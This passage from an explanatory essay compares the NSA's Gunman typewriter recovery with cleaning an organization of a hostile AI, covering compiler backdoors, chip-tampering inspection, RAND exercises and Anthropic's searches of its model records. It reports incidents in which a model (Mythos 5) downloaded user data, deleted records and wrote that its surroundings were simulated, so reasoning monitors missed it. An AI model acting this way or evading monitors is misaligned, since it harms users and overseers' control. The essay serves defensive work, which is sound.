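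A matching hash proves only that the program is the same as the reference copy. If the AI had already altered the program when staff made that copy, both will contain the change, so the copy needs to predate the intrusion. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company identified it only in August. An organization that deletes its backups after 90 days would have had no copy from before a January intrusion if it had discovered the intrusion in August.

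It may seem that programmers could avoid the problem by rebuilding their software from source code, the text that people write and can read. In a 1984 lecture titled *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained why this can fail. A computer doesn't run source code directly. A program called a compiler first translates it into machine code, and an attacker can hide a change in the compiler:

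1. The attacker alters the compiler so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. He alters it again so that whenever it translates the source code of the compiler itself, it adds both alterations to the result.
3. He runs the altered compiler once to produce a working copy, installs that copy, and restores the original source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, so a programmer who reads every line will find nothing. If she suspects the compiler and rebuilds it from its clean source, she has to use the existing compiler, which puts both alterations back. Thompson added that such changes become harder to detect at lower levels of the machine, such as the built-in code that controls a processor.

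The computer scientist David Wheeler later developed a test for this attack. A programmer translates the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. She compares the final product with what the suspect compiler produces from that source code. If the compiler works properly in other respects, the two should match exactly, and a difference may reveal a hidden change. The second compiler can have flaws, but it must not contain the same hidden change. This is easier to satisfy than a requirement for a fully trusted compiler, though an AI with months of access might have altered several compilers. A copy from an old disk that nobody has connected since the AI gained access would be a good choice.

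Reinstalling a computer's main software leaves in place its firmware, the software stored inside components such as disk drives and network cards. A component's report that its firmware is unchanged is not good evidence, because altered firmware could produce the same report. Someone may have to read the component's memory with a separate device, much as the NSA had to look inside the typewriter's bar instead of trusting the typewriter because it worked normally.

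### Looking for changes inside chips

According to Maneki, the NSA's main X-ray machine for finding implants could reveal a mass of circuits inside a metal bar. But a malicious change to a modern chip may affect only a few of its millions of parts.

In the 2023 study *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find such changes. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations. Each generation is named by a size in nanometers (nm), and smaller numbers generally mean smaller parts. Each chip contains hundreds of thousands of cells, which are small standard circuits that perform a simple logical operation or just fill space.

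The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one of them changed the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains. Each chip then differed from its file in ten places. In six, the chip had a different cell from the one in the file, and in four, it had a working cell where the file showed filler. The other researchers, who did not know where the changes were, ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design.

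| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Time to take the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, some caused by dust and debris, which was few enough for people to check by eye. Inspectors who have the original design can therefore find very small changes, but the method has two serious drawbacks.

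The first is time. The 28 nm chip covered just under one square millimeter. A large AI processor covers about 800 square millimeters, so one microscope working at the same rate would take more than three years to photograph it. The processor's parts are also smaller, so they would probably need finer pictures.

The second is that inspection destroys the chip. The NSA could have returned a clean typewriter to an office, but nobody can use a chip after someone has ground its back off, so inspectors can examine only a sample. How much they learn depends on where the attack took place. If the attacker changed the factory's master files, every chip in the batch has the same flaw, and examining one may be enough. If someone swapped individual chips during shipping, inspectors learn much less from a sample. If one chip in a hundred were altered, a random sample of 50 from a large stock would include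 an altered one only about 40 percent of the time.

Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same pictures in 2026 to find out why the 28 nm chip had been so difficult. They compared the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in each cell. They averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell, which reduced the effect of dirt and blur, and their method found all 40 of the original changes. But on the 65 nm chip, it raised many more false alarms than the old method.

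They also found pairs of cells that do different jobs but have the same pattern of vias. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had none that matched perfectly. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. Better microscopes alone would not solve this, because the problem comes partly from the cells' design and gets worse as cells shrink.

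To show why this matters, the researchers designed an attack on a small processor that checks whether a program may use protected parts of the machine. On a 28 nm version, swapping two cells made every program pass the check. They did not manufacture the chip, but the swapped cells would look the same as the originals in pictures like those from 2023.

The proposed defense is to leave the confusing cells out of a chip's design, so that if an attacker inserts one, it won't resemble anything that belongs there. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013 percent. But like the NSA's reference standards, this defense has to be prepared before the adversary has access. Designers must exclude the cells before the factory makes the chip, so the method can't help staff with a room full of suspect computers.

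Both studies assume that the design itself has not been tampered with. If an AI had altered the design before it went to the factory, the finished chip would match the altered file and the inspection would find nothing. Dorschel and colleagues also limit their attacker to swapping standard cells, because they see no practical defense against a factory that can change anything.

X-rays could in principle image a chip without destroying it, but the necessary equipment is very different from the NSA's portable machine. *BeST* (2026), which presents a method for reconstructing three-dimensional images, describes experiments that included imaging part of an ordinary 40 nm microcontroller. The researchers used a synchrotron in Hamburg, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, and the chip still had to be thinned from the back first. They were testing their imaging method, not searching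 for tampering.

Despite these difficulties, staff recovering from a hostile AI should begin with whatever it could most easily alter over a network, including firmware, user accounts and backups, rather than with chips. An AI could change software in seconds, but to alter a chip it would have to change the chip's files before production and then wait months for the result. The NSA's order was different, since it examined the well-guarded cipher machines before the typewriters. Staff should suspect the chips mainly if the AI had access to a supplier long enough ago for altered ones to have arrived.

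### Secrecy, scale and sabotage

Ambassador Hartman learned of Gunman from a handwritten note. People planning to remove a hostile AI would need similar precautions, because it might be reading their email and listening to their calls. In the scenario for the RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later investigators trace it to AI agents spreading through networks worldwide. Players in one exercise pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system, so the government would need another way to communicate that it could trust.

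In one respect, secrecy would be easier than in Moscow, where the KGB could have reacted at any point during the months of preparation, shipping and searching. A program cannot react on a computer without power, so staff would need to keep their plan secret only until they had switched off or disconnected every machine running the AI. They could then work openly, using paper and clean computers. But they would have to know where all the copies were, and the NSA did not know how many typewriters the embassy had until it made a hurried count.

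A copy of the AI outside the organization would change the problem. Vermeer examined three ways the United States might act alone against an AI that had spread worldwide: exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to fight it. He found none reliable. By his rough calculation, covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 nuclear explosions, and data center walls might protect the computers inside. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack.

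His analysis of an internet shutdown shows that the Moscow approach fits a global network poorly. One option is to turn off the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, so turning them off is more practical than disconnecting over 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. But many other computers keep copies of the address records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from every infected machine without using the internet to coordinate.

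Gunman is therefore a much better guide for one site than for the world. Even one site may have too many computers to replace. If an organization has 10,000 suspect computers and can get only 500 clean ones, it has a shortage like the NSA's shortage of typewriters. It could use the clean machines for its most sensitive work and send encrypted messages between them over the suspect network. The network would then have to deliver the messages but would not have to keep them secret, much as the lower floors of the new chancery had to support the secure floors but did not have to be free of bugs.

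The biggest difference from Moscow may be that the KGB did not want to break the typewriters. A broken machine would have been useless for spying, and a repairman might have found the implant. So the NSA could leave about 200 old typewriters in service while it studied the ones it had taken. A hostile AI might destroy data, disable equipment or copy itself elsewhere once it noticed people removing it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

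Sabotage can also be harder to detect than spying. The typewriter implants had to transmit to be useful, which gave sweep teams at least a chance of noticing them. A program meant to wipe a disk on a certain date can stay inactive until then. Dorschel and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary testing is unlikely to set off a malicious circuit in a chip if the event that triggers it is rare enough.

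In Moscow, the NSA prepared for months, replaced equipment quietly and investigated afterward. That worked, but staff facing a hostile AI would usually do better to disconnect the machines first, even if that alerts the AI and loses some evidence, because the expected loss grows with every day the AI can act. An exception would be a machine that controls something people depend on, such as hospital equipment, where a sudden shutdown might do more harm than a short delay.

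In the RAND exercises, players wanted a plan for identifying compromised systems and shutting them down, along with backups that could restore essential services such as finance, food and health care. They also wanted to know how to shut down particular systems, because they feared the effects of turning everything off. These are the opinions of officials and analysts in four two-hour games, so they don't show that the measures would work. But many players thought existing capabilities were inadequate, which matters because clean backups and spare equipment have to be prepared in advance.

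Researchers disagree about how much such preparation could achieve against an AI far more capable than people. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A reply to RAND's work, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, considers this optimistic but supports the attempt, partly because defenses that stopped a rogue AI would also stop a person using an obedient AI to do harm. Physical limits do help in some cases, since no AI can alter a disk in a locked drawer, but they help less when people have to connect the disk to another device.

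### AI as an inspector

AI could examine far more material than the NSA's technicians, who looked at X-rays one at a time. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for others. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

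The company's earlier search, which used AI agents to look through about 141,000 records, was less reassuring because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident was in those tests, and staff noticed the omission only while gathering records to share with METR. As with the embassy's sweeps, the number of items searched was a poor guide to how much could have been missed.

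An inspecting AI can also be misled by the AI it inspects. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier reasoning, and these copies were much more likely than the original to recognize signs of a real system. An AI inspector may therefore do better with raw evidence than with the inspected AI's explanation of it.

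Engineers can safely give some work even to an AI that nobody trusts. Suppose they need a program to control a lock and want to be sure it opens only for the right code. An AI can write the program along with a mathematical proof that it meets this requirement. A proof checker, which is a fairly small program, then tests each step by fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step is false, no matter who wrote it or why.

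The engineers still have to trust that their requirement covers everything they want, since a lock that opens only for the right code might still send that code to someone else. They also need a sound proof checker and a computer that runs it correctly, and a compromised compiler could add something to the program after the proof had passed. But securing one small checker is much easier than securing all the software in a building. The engineers could run the checker on several unrelated machines, including some made before the AI existed, and investigate if the results differed.

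Inspecting chips may not need advanced AI. The Bochum researchers had hoped that machine learning would find the changes they missed, but Dorschel and colleagues found them with a fixed procedure that compares the positions of dots. A person who doubts a result can therefore check it against the picture.

Vermeer also considers AI programs that would hunt a rogue AI and delete it from infected computers. They would need to break into those machines, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. He doubts that a program could defeat such an opponent while remaining under control, because the restrictions that control it might also make it lose. But defenders could run the program in whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power one machine at a time. The idea is still speculative, and an organization that released such a program might lose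 control of it and have to remove it as well as the rogue AI.

Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson from its experience, advising defenders to have a capable AI model "vetted and ready before an incident" on their own computers, according to the technology news site The Stack. Commercial models may refuse to analyze an attack because their safety rules treat the material as dangerous, and using them sends sensitive data outside the organization.

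Vetting such a model is harder than X-raying a typewriter. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave. An organization could reduce the risk by giving the same files to two models from different developers and having people check a random selection of the files that both models passed. Two copies of one model would work less well because they would tend to overlook the same things.
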